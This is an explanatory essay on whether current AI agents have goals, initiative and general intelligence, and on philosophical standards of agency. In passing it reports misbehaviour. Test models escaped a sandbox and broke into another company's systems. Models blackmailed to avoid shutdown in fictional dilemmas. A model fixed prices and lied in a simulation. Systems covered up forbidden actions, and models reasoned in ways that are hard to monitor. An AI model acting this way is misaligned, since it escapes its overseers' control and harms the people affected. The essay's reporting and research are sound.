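# Strategic agency in AI: judging whether current systems have goals, initiative and self-directed learning, and whether they are generally intelligent

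## What is in dispute, and how AI agents work

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, refers to AI with broad ability at or above the human level. The term has no agreed definition, and people often use it alongside other claims about a system: that it has its own goals, acts on its own initiative and directs its own learning. Researchers mostly agree on what current systems score on tests, but disagree about which of these claims the scores support.

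The disagreement became very public in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on the social network X that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold.

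Brockman was fairly open about the vagueness of the term. In remarks that Siegler (2026) quotes from the trade press in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term once had legal consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer did. He was speaking for himself, and OpenAI made no official claim that Astra is AGI, as Horne (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*.

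Huang's standard for AGI has changed. In March he defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that his September post did not mention this benchmark. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Fox Business, 2026) attributes another definition to him and Nvidia, top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardised tests. Eleven days before the post, he had called such milestones "kind of senseless" on an earnings call, a remark that *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) compares with the post. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, so the critic Gary Marcus had reason to ask whether Huang had a financial incentive, though an incentive does not make the claim false. The problem is that the same model could meet one definition and fail the other.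 For example, it could come top in every professional exam before anyone had seen it build a company.

OpenAI's definition of AGI has a similar problem. Fox Business gives it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which combines autonomy with ability. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) attributes to OpenAI a definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which leaves out autonomy.

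### Six separate questions

At least six questions hide in claims of this kind, and a system can pass on one of them while failing on another.

A system is goal-directed to the degree that the pursuit of some outcome explains what it does. A navigation app is slightly goal-directed, because it works out a new route after every wrong turn until the driver reaches the address. Initiative means starting an activity or adopting an objective that nobody requested, and the app has none because it never proposes a trip.

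It is easy to misjudge whether a system starts things unasked, because the answer depends largely on whether a step within an assigned task counts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fox Business that Astra, while researching a supply chain for chips, had reported a part of the chain he had not thought to ask about. That is modest initiative, within a larger objective that Altman had set.

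Self-directed learning means choosing what to learn, gathering the necessary experience, judging progress and retaining the result. It requires more than continual learning, which means learning during use and retaining what is learned. A spam filter that adjusts itself whenever a user flags a message learns continually, but it is not self-directed because its users choose what it learns from.

Strategic reasoning means choosing actions by considering how others will respond and what will follow over many steps. Chess engines do this better than any human when playing chess. They are not considered generally intelligent, because they cannot do other tasks, such as drafting a letter.

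Whether a system is free depends on what "autonomy" means, and the word has a weak sense and a strong one. A system is weakly autonomous if it acts without outside steering, and strongly autonomous if it acts on goals that it has set or endorsed. An agent that works all night on a job from its user has weak autonomy, but this is not evidence of strong autonomy. A system can also complete a task without even weak autonomy. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours".

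General intelligence has two dimensions, breadth and level of ability. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes from the breadth of those early models that AGI arrived with them some years ago. Joscha Bach, a longstanding AGI researcher, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact and would learn from far less text. If Agüera y Arcas is right, those early chatbots were generally intelligent but lacked initiative, since they wrote only when somebody wrote to them.

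### How developers make a model

The source of a behaviour determines which of the six questions it bears on, and identifying that source requires knowing how a current system works. At its centre is a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text. The network is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called weights. It takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next "token", which may be a word or part of one.

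In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text. At each position, it assigns a probability *p* to the word that comes next in the text. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce −log *p*, a penalty that is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. To write, software picks a word using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas thinks this simple exercise yields so much because good prediction requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

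A model fresh from this stage will continue any text in any manner. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions and to speak as a character, a stable persona that is usually a helpful assistant. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score, called reward. For example, the model might try many times to fix a faulty program. An automatic check scores each attempt, perhaps by running the program, and training then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. People choose the tasks and design the scoring, but they now have some help. Fried reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training.

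Reward is a number that the training procedure uses to change a model's weights. Training a model this way does not show that it wants reward, or that it wants whatever the designers meant the reward to measure. The model may have learned a goal or only habits that happened to score well, and determining which requires further evidence.

Developers normally fix a model's weights when training ends. All users of a given version then run the same weights, and no conversation changes them. Information specific to a task has to be in the context, the text available to the model at a given moment. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the context includes every message, every file the model has read and the output of every command, according to Anthropic's *Best practices*. The context window, the space for this text, is limited, and the model performs worse as it fills.

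### How an agent runs

A model by itself only produces text. To let it act, engineers put it in a harness, the software that feeds it observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory. The harness runs a loop, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the one in OpenAI's own coding agent. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a user types "fix the bug in the auth module" (the part of a program that handles logins), and the work goes roughly as follows.

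1. The harness puts the request together with the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools, and passes all of this to the model as context.
2. The model writes out some reasoning and then a tool call, a line of text in a fixed format that names an action, such as opening a file.
3. The harness checks that it has permission for the action, carries it out and adds the result to the context.
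4. The model runs again on the longer text. This time it may call for the existing tests, and in later rounds edit the code, test again and clear up a formatting error that the edit introduced.
5. Sooner or later the model writes a message to the user in place of a tool call. This ends the turn, and control goes back to the user, as OpenAI explains.

The model does the reasoning, and the harness does nearly everything else. One harness can run quite different models. The Codex harness, for example, works with models other than OpenAI's, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026). A model may also behave rather differently depending on its harness.

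Long jobs produce more text than the context window can hold, so someone or something has to choose what to keep. The older remedy was compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. Each round can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that with Astra, Codex can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and the model can search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes other methods its engineers use. A harness can delete stale results from the context, and a model can start subagents, which work on part of the task in a fresh context. An agent can therefore resume work the next day with a good record of what went wrong, even though its weights have not changed.

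An AI agent is a model running in a harness that lets it act repeatedly towards a result. This doesn't settle whether it has agency, the capacity to act on goals in light of how things are, because people dispute what else agency requires. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) separates the two by coining "agenticness" for the engineering property. She requires an agent to have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue objectives through several planned steps, and maintain and update a representation of its surroundings. A coding agent plausibly meets all three requirements. But Bent allows the objectives to be "externally specified or internally generated", so a system can qualify without originating any of its goals.

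### Where the objective comes from

People supply objectives at several points in this process. Engineers decide to train the network to predict text, and they choose the text. In reinforcement learning, they decide what earns reward. The developer's standing instructions define the model's job, and the permissions in the harness limit how the model may do it. The user's request comes last, and it is the only one of these that an onlooker normally sees.

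The model chooses many of the steps between the request and the result. When the user asked the coding agent for a repair, the model added the step of fixing a formatting error in order to complete it. OpenAI reports that Astra, working in Codex, can ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits when the decision is consequential. Subagents follow instructions that a model derived from a person's request. Some agents also start when no user is present, because a person scheduled them to.

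When people say that nobody told an agent to do something, they may therefore mean only that the user didn't ask for it. The action may still have come from the agent's standing instructions, or from training that rewarded that kind of step. Anyone who claims that an agent has an objective of its own has to rule out these sources first, and outsiders can seldom inspect the training.

### What agents can do, and why the answers matter

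As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They operate ordinary desktop and web programs, find previously unknown security flaws in well-defended software, and have helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

With systems this capable, the six questions matter for responsibility, safety and moral status. If an agent deletes a company's records because of a careless instruction, the person who gave the instruction bears some responsibility; if training had made deletion a habitual way of finishing jobs, the developer bears more. Blaming the agent itself would make sense only if it had some control over its own goals, and carrying out an assigned job does not show that it does. Safety depends on what a system will do without human direction. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had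 escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the usual safeguards, left the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI also found its written reasoning harder to monitor, and such reasoning is some of the best evidence of what an agent is pursuing. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day of Huang's post. It is less clear how the six questions bear on moral status, meaning whether a system's interests count for its own sake. If moral status rests on having desires that can go unmet, the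 question about goals bears on it directly, but if it rests on the capacity to feel, a system could have goals, initiative and general intelligence and still lack moral status.

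## Deciding which system is being judged: the model, the character or the whole agent

A claim that an AI agent has a goal could be about the model's weights, one running conversation, the character the model plays, or the whole agent, meaning the model together with its harness and memory. People often switch between these without noticing, and the switch can change whether the claim is true.

Suppose the buyer and seller of a used car each leave the negotiating to an AI agent. Both agents run on the same model, with identical weights. One has instructions to sell the car for as much as possible, the other to buy it for as little as possible. The seller's agent opens at $9,000 and emphasises the new tyres. The buyer's agent offers $6,500 and asks for the service history, which has a two-year gap. They settle at $7,600. The pursuit of a high or low price explains nearly everything each agent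 wrote, so both sides show goal-directed behaviour, but it is harder to say what has the goals.

### The weights

The weights are a natural first choice for the system to judge, because they persist after each conversation ends and everything the model writes depends on them. If a model had a hidden aim that appeared no matter who was using it, that aim would have to be stored in the weights.

But the weights can't have the goal of a high price for the car, because an agent running on the same weights bargained just as hard for a low one. At most, the weights have a disposition to produce whatever text advances the goal given in the instructions. One could call this a goal of following instructions, but a habit of following them would produce the same emails.

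Murray Shanahan, of DeepMind and Imperial College London, goes further and denies that the underlying model has goals of any kind. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model, together with the software that samples its words, as a simulator. Given an opening that introduces a helpful assistant, it continues the text as such a character would. It can equally well play a rejected lover or a murderous computer, since its training text contains many examples of both. According to the paper, the simulator doesn't choose these parts to serve an agenda of its own. Because "it is role-play all the way down", users who coax a chatbot into making threats have not exposed its true nature.

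There may not be one definite character. Shanahan and colleagues compare the situation to a game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot can give answers that fit its earlier ones and then name an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, so no object was fixed beforehand. Shanahan and colleagues think that many characters are likewise compatible with the text so far, and that each new line rules some out. They concede that an agent could fix its object by recording it in a hidden monologue. Current agents do write private reasoning, so the comparison suits them less well than it suited the chatbots of 2023.

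A larger limitation is that the account describes base models, fresh from pre-training. The account itself notes that further training may start to break down the distinction between simulator and character. The argument that a model has no goals because it only predicts the next word is also hasty. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the "redescription fallacy". It ignores the later training and treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does.

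### One running conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour makes sense as the behaviour of something with that desire, whether or not it has a real mind. The quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to a thread, the memory of a single conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware running it. Chalmers compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have one set of memories at work and another at home.

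On this view, the car sale involves two threads and therefore two quasi-agents, so one can want a high price and the other a low one without contradiction. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on mechanical matters and sidesteps experience. That may be a fair criticism of an account of minds, but it matters less here, because the mechanics of memory determine which objective carries over from one step to the next.

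Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, argues that only the transcript persists through a conversation. He regards the lasting companion as an illusion, since a data centre in Vancouver might produce one reply and a data centre in Virginia the next. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, with the context as its record, so it doesn't matter which machine computes each step. They borrow a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a pattern is real if it allows a more efficient description than listing every physical detail. Anyone can predict the seller's next counteroffer by supposing that the seller's agent wants more money, which nobody could do by tracing the arithmetic in a data centre. Keeling and Street don't try to prove that passing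 this test is enough for having a mind, but they claim that if it is, characters plausibly have minds.

Treating a single conversation as the system being judged is less convincing when a task extends beyond that conversation. If one repair job uses fresh context windows and subagents, counting each thread separately would divide the job among a dozen systems. This view also doesn't explain why thousands of unconnected conversations with the same product show the same manners and scruples.

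### The trained character

The character is a better candidate for explaining what those conversations have in common. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out Anthropic's version of this idea. In pre-training, a model learns to simulate many personas, because predicting what people write requires some grasp of what they believe and want. Later training selects and refines one of these personas, called the Assistant. Users are then mainly dealing with the Assistant, much as a reader deals with a character in a novel.

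This account helps to explain some odd results. When researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code, the models also began to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world. The sort of person who would slip flaws into a customer's code is likely to be malicious in other ways too. The broader change disappears if the users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, since writing it is then simply helpful. Marks and colleagues also cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controls this kind of misbehaviour. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters.

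On this account, the same Assistant acted for both the buyer and the seller in the car sale. Its goal was to help whoever it was working for, and seeking a high or low price was only a means to that, as it would be for a professional negotiator who sells cars for one client and buys them for another. The account also suggests that if both agents refused to lie about the mileage, even to their clients' disadvantage, their refusal would be better evidence of what the character is like than their haggling was.

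Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all the goal-seeking comes from the character. On one extreme view, called the "shoggoth" view after a fictional monster, the model is an alien agent wearing the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system, and any goals belong to the characters it runs. They also describe an intermediate case, in which a simple router switches between characters. If training rewarded keeping users engaged, the router might keep switching until it found a character that held the user's attention, though no character had that aim.

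In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in the user's voice announcing that a coin flip would decide between two tasks. Heads meant solving a maths problem about dice, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. The passage stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, which changed the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, the model generally favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred. The version from before the later training gave the two results roughly even odds. The Assistant wasn't speaking in these passages, so the trained model's preferences affect more than what the Assistant says. This counts against the view that the trained model is still a neutral predictor. It is not much evidence for a shoggoth, however, because the preferences match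 the Assistant's and may have spread to other text. Outside the format of a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 usually shows no sign of coherent goals. When given only a request for a poem about cats, without that format, it treated the words as part of a computer file and continued the file.

### The model with its harness and memory

The whole agent is what sends the emails. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a philosophical case for judging the whole agent, arguing that a wide range of theories of belief and desire apply to "language agents", which store these states as written text. One theory might exclude them because it requires an internal structure more like a human's.

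Shanahan's later work also moves in this direction. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could narrow the gap between playing at having desires and having them. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) gives the example of asking a simple chatbot whether a pot is full of water. The chatbot cannot check, so talk of its "belief" about the pot is loose. Such talk needs less caution when the system can check with a camera and a robot body.

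In the car sale, this candidate gives two agents with opposed goals, and each agent lasts as long as its instructions and notes. If the seller replaced the model with one from another company, the agent would still try to get a high price, but changing one line of the instructions would reverse its goal without changing the weights.

That makes the whole agent a good unit for predicting what will happen and deciding what to switch off. But its boundaries are vague, so someone has to decide whether it includes its subagents, or a file of notes that the user can edit.

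### Whether a played character's goals are anybody's

An obvious objection to attributing goals to a character is that nobody actually has those goals. Hamlet wants revenge, but nobody in the theatre does. Similarly, when a chatbot writes that it wants to survive, Shanahan and colleagues say that there is "no-one at home", only a system playing a character that wants to survive.

An agent that is only playing a character can still do real harm, because its tools, such as an email account, are real. Shanahan and colleagues themselves note that if a chatbot with access to banking tools tricks a user into sending money, it is little comfort that it was only playing a swindler. They concede that once the role-play has real effects, the distinction between acting for oneself and playing someone who does begins to look "a little moot". Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude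 Opus 4.6, asked to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. An observer who ignored the character's aim because it was fictional would have predicted its behavior badly.

The disagreement is largely about whether there is anyone behind the character. Keeling and Street consider two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a subservient bard. Attributing desires to the queen helps to predict the game, but Keeling and Street count two minds at the table, not four, because the players' own minds explain everything the characters do, including why the queen stops ruling at dinner time. If a language model had aims of its own, as the shoggoth view holds, it would be like a player, and the character's goals would be pretence. If it has none, there is no player whose goals could replace the character's in the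 explanation. The objection is therefore weaker than the comparison with Hamlet suggests, at least when the question is what explains behaviour. It is much stronger when the question is about blame or moral status, where it matters whether anything is really at stake for whatever has the goal. Theories of agency differ on how much must be at stake for something to have a goal.

### How stable the character is

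A character can explain behaviour across conversations only if it stays much the same from one to the next. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how far training can keep a character stable. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests.

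The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1%. They then tried conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The model did as well with 3 million tokens of these conversations as with 85 million tokens of the rewritten dilemmas, and it did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. In a separate experiment, training on a mix of documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

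Giving advice to a troubled user is very different from acting as an agent that must decide whether to blackmail someone, so these results are good evidence that training can shape something more general than a list of forbidden acts. But the character did not account for all of the model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even the later Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model had not fully attached to the Claude persona.

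Seven months later, the same company's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less encouraging. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also listed real incidents, including AI systems attacking people's computers and trying to cover up forbidden actions. The two reports are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over to particular tests, mostly on older and smaller models, and their own first attempt produced the kind of narrow change Lindsey describes. His note should weigh more in judging current systems because it covers wider experience with more capable models. It is reasonable to treat the character as a real regularity, but someone who has observed it in chat shouldn't assume that it will hold when the model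 is working alone with tools.

### Using evidence about the wrong candidate

Many bad verdicts come from testing one of these three systems and drawing a conclusion about another. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". The model was probably filling in a familiar character to fit an opening about a secret goal, since paperclips are the stock example in stories about AI takeover and nothing in Claude's training plausibly rewarded making them. Someone who reported this as the discovery of a hidden goal in the weights might therefore be attributing the character's goal to the model.

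Reassuring evidence can mislead in the same way. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or it might switch, for that topic only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The second character would be honest, and examining its motives would reveal nothing wrong, but the system as a whole would be deceiving its users. A model's written reasoning raises a similar problem, because it may leave out much of what the model computes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

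People also credit the wrong system for successes. Astra's score on a test of learning unfamiliar games depends partly on the harness, so it measures the model and harness together, not the model alone.

An investigator can test where a goal comes from by changing one part of the system and holding the rest fixed. In the car sale, they could swap the two agents' instructions, rename the assistant, clear the notes or put in a different model. If whichever agent has the seller's instructions pushes for a high price through all of these changes, the goal was the seller's, delegated to an agent. If some other aim appears under every instruction and name, and disappears only when the model changes, its most likely source is the model's weights.

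## Choosing a standard of agency

Two people can judge the same system on the same behavior and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because their standards for agency differ. Five standards cover most of the positions people take on AI. A thermostat nearly meets the most permissive standard, and probably no existing machine meets the strictest.

The standards are easier to tell apart if we apply them to simpler systems as well as to a coding agent. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes two other examples. A sponge larva has only a precursor to a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of a room by wandering around it, starts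 up from time to time to check for dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a method of predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against AlphaZero can't follow its calculations, but if she supposes that it wants to win and has noticed her undefended queen, she can predict that it will take the queen. The method becomes a standard if we add that a system has a goal whenever attributing that goal helps to predict, understand or control what it does. Dung adopts this as a minimal sense of goal-directedness in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. Like Dennett, he thinks the patterns of behaviour behind such predictions are real regardless of who interprets them.

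People already apply this standard to one another. They decide that a colleague wants a coffee without examining her brain. If a coding agent's behavior is just as predictable from what it seems to be trying to do, anyone who denies that it has a goal should explain what is missing.

The usual complaint about the standard is that it is too broad. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, note that broad definitions of an agent can include thermostats and even soap bubbles. Dung partly answers this by requiring that attributing a goal add something. Saying that a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right adds nothing, since there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining. The thermostat is harder to exclude because it does keep returning the room to 20 degrees after somebody opens a window. But "it switches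 on below 20 degrees" predicts everything that "it wants the room to be warm" predicts, without being longer. A goal can add more or less to the best mechanical description, and researchers have since built formal measures on this idea.

Another objection is that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence. At a symposium in May 2026, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models reproduce patterns in linguistic data and have no beliefs, desires or intentions, even if they behave as if they did (Facal 2026, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*). Her argument has little force against someone who accepts Dennett's view that having beliefs and desires just is behaving in ways that can be reliably predicted by attributing them. To press the objection, a critic needs a standard of agency that also considers what produces the behaviour.

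### Beliefs and desires that cause actions

By Donald Davidson's standard, as Fourie (2026) summarises it in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, a person acts for a reason when a belief and a "pro-attitude", such as a desire, make sense of the action and cause it. Suppose a woman wants fresh air and believes that opening the window will provide it. If she opens the window for that reason, she has acted. If she trips and knocks it open, she has not, because her belief and desire didn't cause it to open. Christian List's similar conditions for agency require states that represent the world, states that motivate and a capacity to act on both.

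Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* asks whether language models meet standards like this. It groups Davidson with Dennett as an "interpretationist", because both work out what a system believes and wants from how it behaves. It contrasts this with representationalism, the view of Jerry Fodor and others that beliefs are internal states which stand for things in the world and have the right effects on the rest of the system.

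The evidence for internal representations is fairly strong. In one experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. They then trained a separate program to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model played equally well in a quarter of the game that the researchers left out of its training. Hattiangadi is right that these systems learn from patterns in data, but what they learn can include a model of whatever produced the patterns.

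A system can represent the board without wanting to win, and the evidence for desires is weaker than the evidence for representations. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe a coding agent as having beliefs about the code, a desire to satisfy the user's specification and an intention to follow its current plan. But they point out that the desire depends on the user's instructions, and that the agent's behaviour may reflect a mix of influences from different stages of training, with no clear ranking among them. They also object that agents start every session with no memory of earlier ones. This objection is weaker now that some agents keep notes and search their own earlier work.

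Goldstein and Levinstein take instability to be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have desires. If a slight change in wording makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. One reply, close to Chalmers's view of conversations, is that each session produces a separate agent with its own desires. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behavior. This second reply needs more support, because a wish to please could explain almost any answer after the fact. It would become a serious hypothesis if it predicted which changes in wording would change the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that whether language models have the stable dispositions that desires require is still an open question. They call for experiments on how a model's strategy in games varies with the prompt.

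### Graded profiles

Other researchers think it is a mistake to ask for a single yes or no on whether a system is an agent. Dung scores a system on five dimensions, so one system can rank above another on some and below it on others.

- Goal-directedness begins with Dennett's minimal sense. At a higher level, the system represents how valuable an outcome is and which actions would lead to it, then chooses accordingly. A creature of habit repeats whatever has worked before without representing the outcome at all.
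- Autonomy means starting to act without somebody's deliberate intervention and, at a higher level, relying on what one has learned more than on what a designer built in.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a human carrying out the last step.
- Planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time. It counts only if the system learned that one step is useful for reaching another.
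- Intentionality means acting for reasons, which for Dung involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and revise them.

Chai and Railton list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. The order roughly follows the steps of an action. A system represents its surroundings and its options, has a goal, works out how well each option would serve the goal, picks one, carries out a sequence of steps, and revises its expectations when the result differs from them. Autonomy is the ability to do all this without outside control.

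Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer regulators and developers a profile of agency that doesn't require humanlike mental states. It covers a system's autonomy, its efficacy, the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its generality. Autonomy runs from level 0, where the system can do only what a person dictates, to level 5, where it performs every task without oversight. A level 3 system does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions, as does a coding agent that works alone until it faces a consequential choice and then waits for an answer. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and how much that environment matters, so the same model can have a harmless profile in a simulation and a dangerous one when it controls a power station.

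These profiles are more informative than a verdict, but they have gaps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide environments into simulated ones, ones that the system influences only through human intermediaries, and physical ones containing tangible objects. An agent that deletes a company's records acts directly on something real but intangible, so it fits none of these well. Their highest level of goal complexity also groups interpreting vague objectives, which coding agents do every day, with the very different ability to generate goals without limit. Profiles from different schemes are hard to compare. For Dung, "autonomy" depends partly on how much a system has learned for itself, while for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel it depends on how little supervision the system needs.

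Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject the attempt to set a standard of agency. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and to machines, in particular social settings, rather than a quantity inside an individual. People can disagree about whether the same chatbot has it. On this view, the useful research question is when and why people start treating a system as an agent who can answer for what it does. They also suspect a motive behind talk of "increasingly agentic" models, since it could let companies shift blame from themselves to their products.

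That suspicion is a good reason not to decide who is responsible on the basis of a high score, but a weaker reason to give up the scores. How long a system can work without help, and what it can change while it does, don't depend on whether anyone regards it as an agent.

### The enactivist standard

Enactivists hold that minds grow out of the activity by which living things sustain themselves. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from a description that most definitions of an agent share: a system does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They then ask what would make each part true, and arrive at three conditions.

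To meet the condition of individuality, a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think that a robot's identity likewise depends on its designers or observers. If every agent needed an observer to mark its boundaries, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell avoids this problem because it produces the membrane that separates it from everything else.

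Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its activity and is not merely moved by outside forces. It doesn't have to supply all the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements, but gliding still seems to be something the bird does.

Normativity means that the system regulates its activity by norms, which enactivists say must come from the system itself. A bacterium swimming towards sugar shows how the three conditions fit together. It continually rebuilds itself, which makes sugar good for it and certain poisons bad for it, so it moves towards the sugar and away from the poisons.

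The definition isn't restricted to living organisms. A later paper, *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), explains that a network of habits can also sustain itself through action and give rise to norms. For example, a philosopher who struggles to get a paragraph right is meeting the demands of an identity she has built up by doing philosophy, not a biological need.

Unlike the others, this standard explains why success should matter to the agent. A thermostat is no worse off in a cold room, but a bacterium that keeps swimming the wrong way may die. It is harder to explain why norms have to come from self-maintenance, since people sometimes give up their lives for a cause. Enactivists can answer that such people are preserving an identity. But if norms can come from an identity acquired through upbringing and practice, it is less obvious why commitments acquired through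 training could never count. According to Facal, the philosopher Jeff Sebo similarly cautioned at the symposium against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, whom biology and socialisation also shape.

### Why language models fail the enactivist conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to systems like ChatGPT. On individuality, they argue that a language model depends on people and outside equipment to keep existing, and that it is hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text passing through the network, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it is computing.

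On normativity, they argue that a model's standards of success come from a training objective that people chose, and that nothing the model does puts its own existence at risk. They add that it can often find its mistakes when asked to check, but doesn't recognise them otherwise.

Barandiaran and Almendros are less strict about interactional asymmetry, which they judge that a model fails only partially. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, but each word it writes becomes part of its input, and memory, planning and tools give it more influence over what happens next. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "library-that-talks", which can carry out tasks with the structure of purposeful action but has no purposes.

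Some of this evidence is out of date. Coding agents now catch errors in their own repairs by running tests, so these systems don't generally fail to notice their mistakes. But noticing a failure doesn't make the norm the agent's own. The tests matter because the user asked for working code and because training rewarded it.

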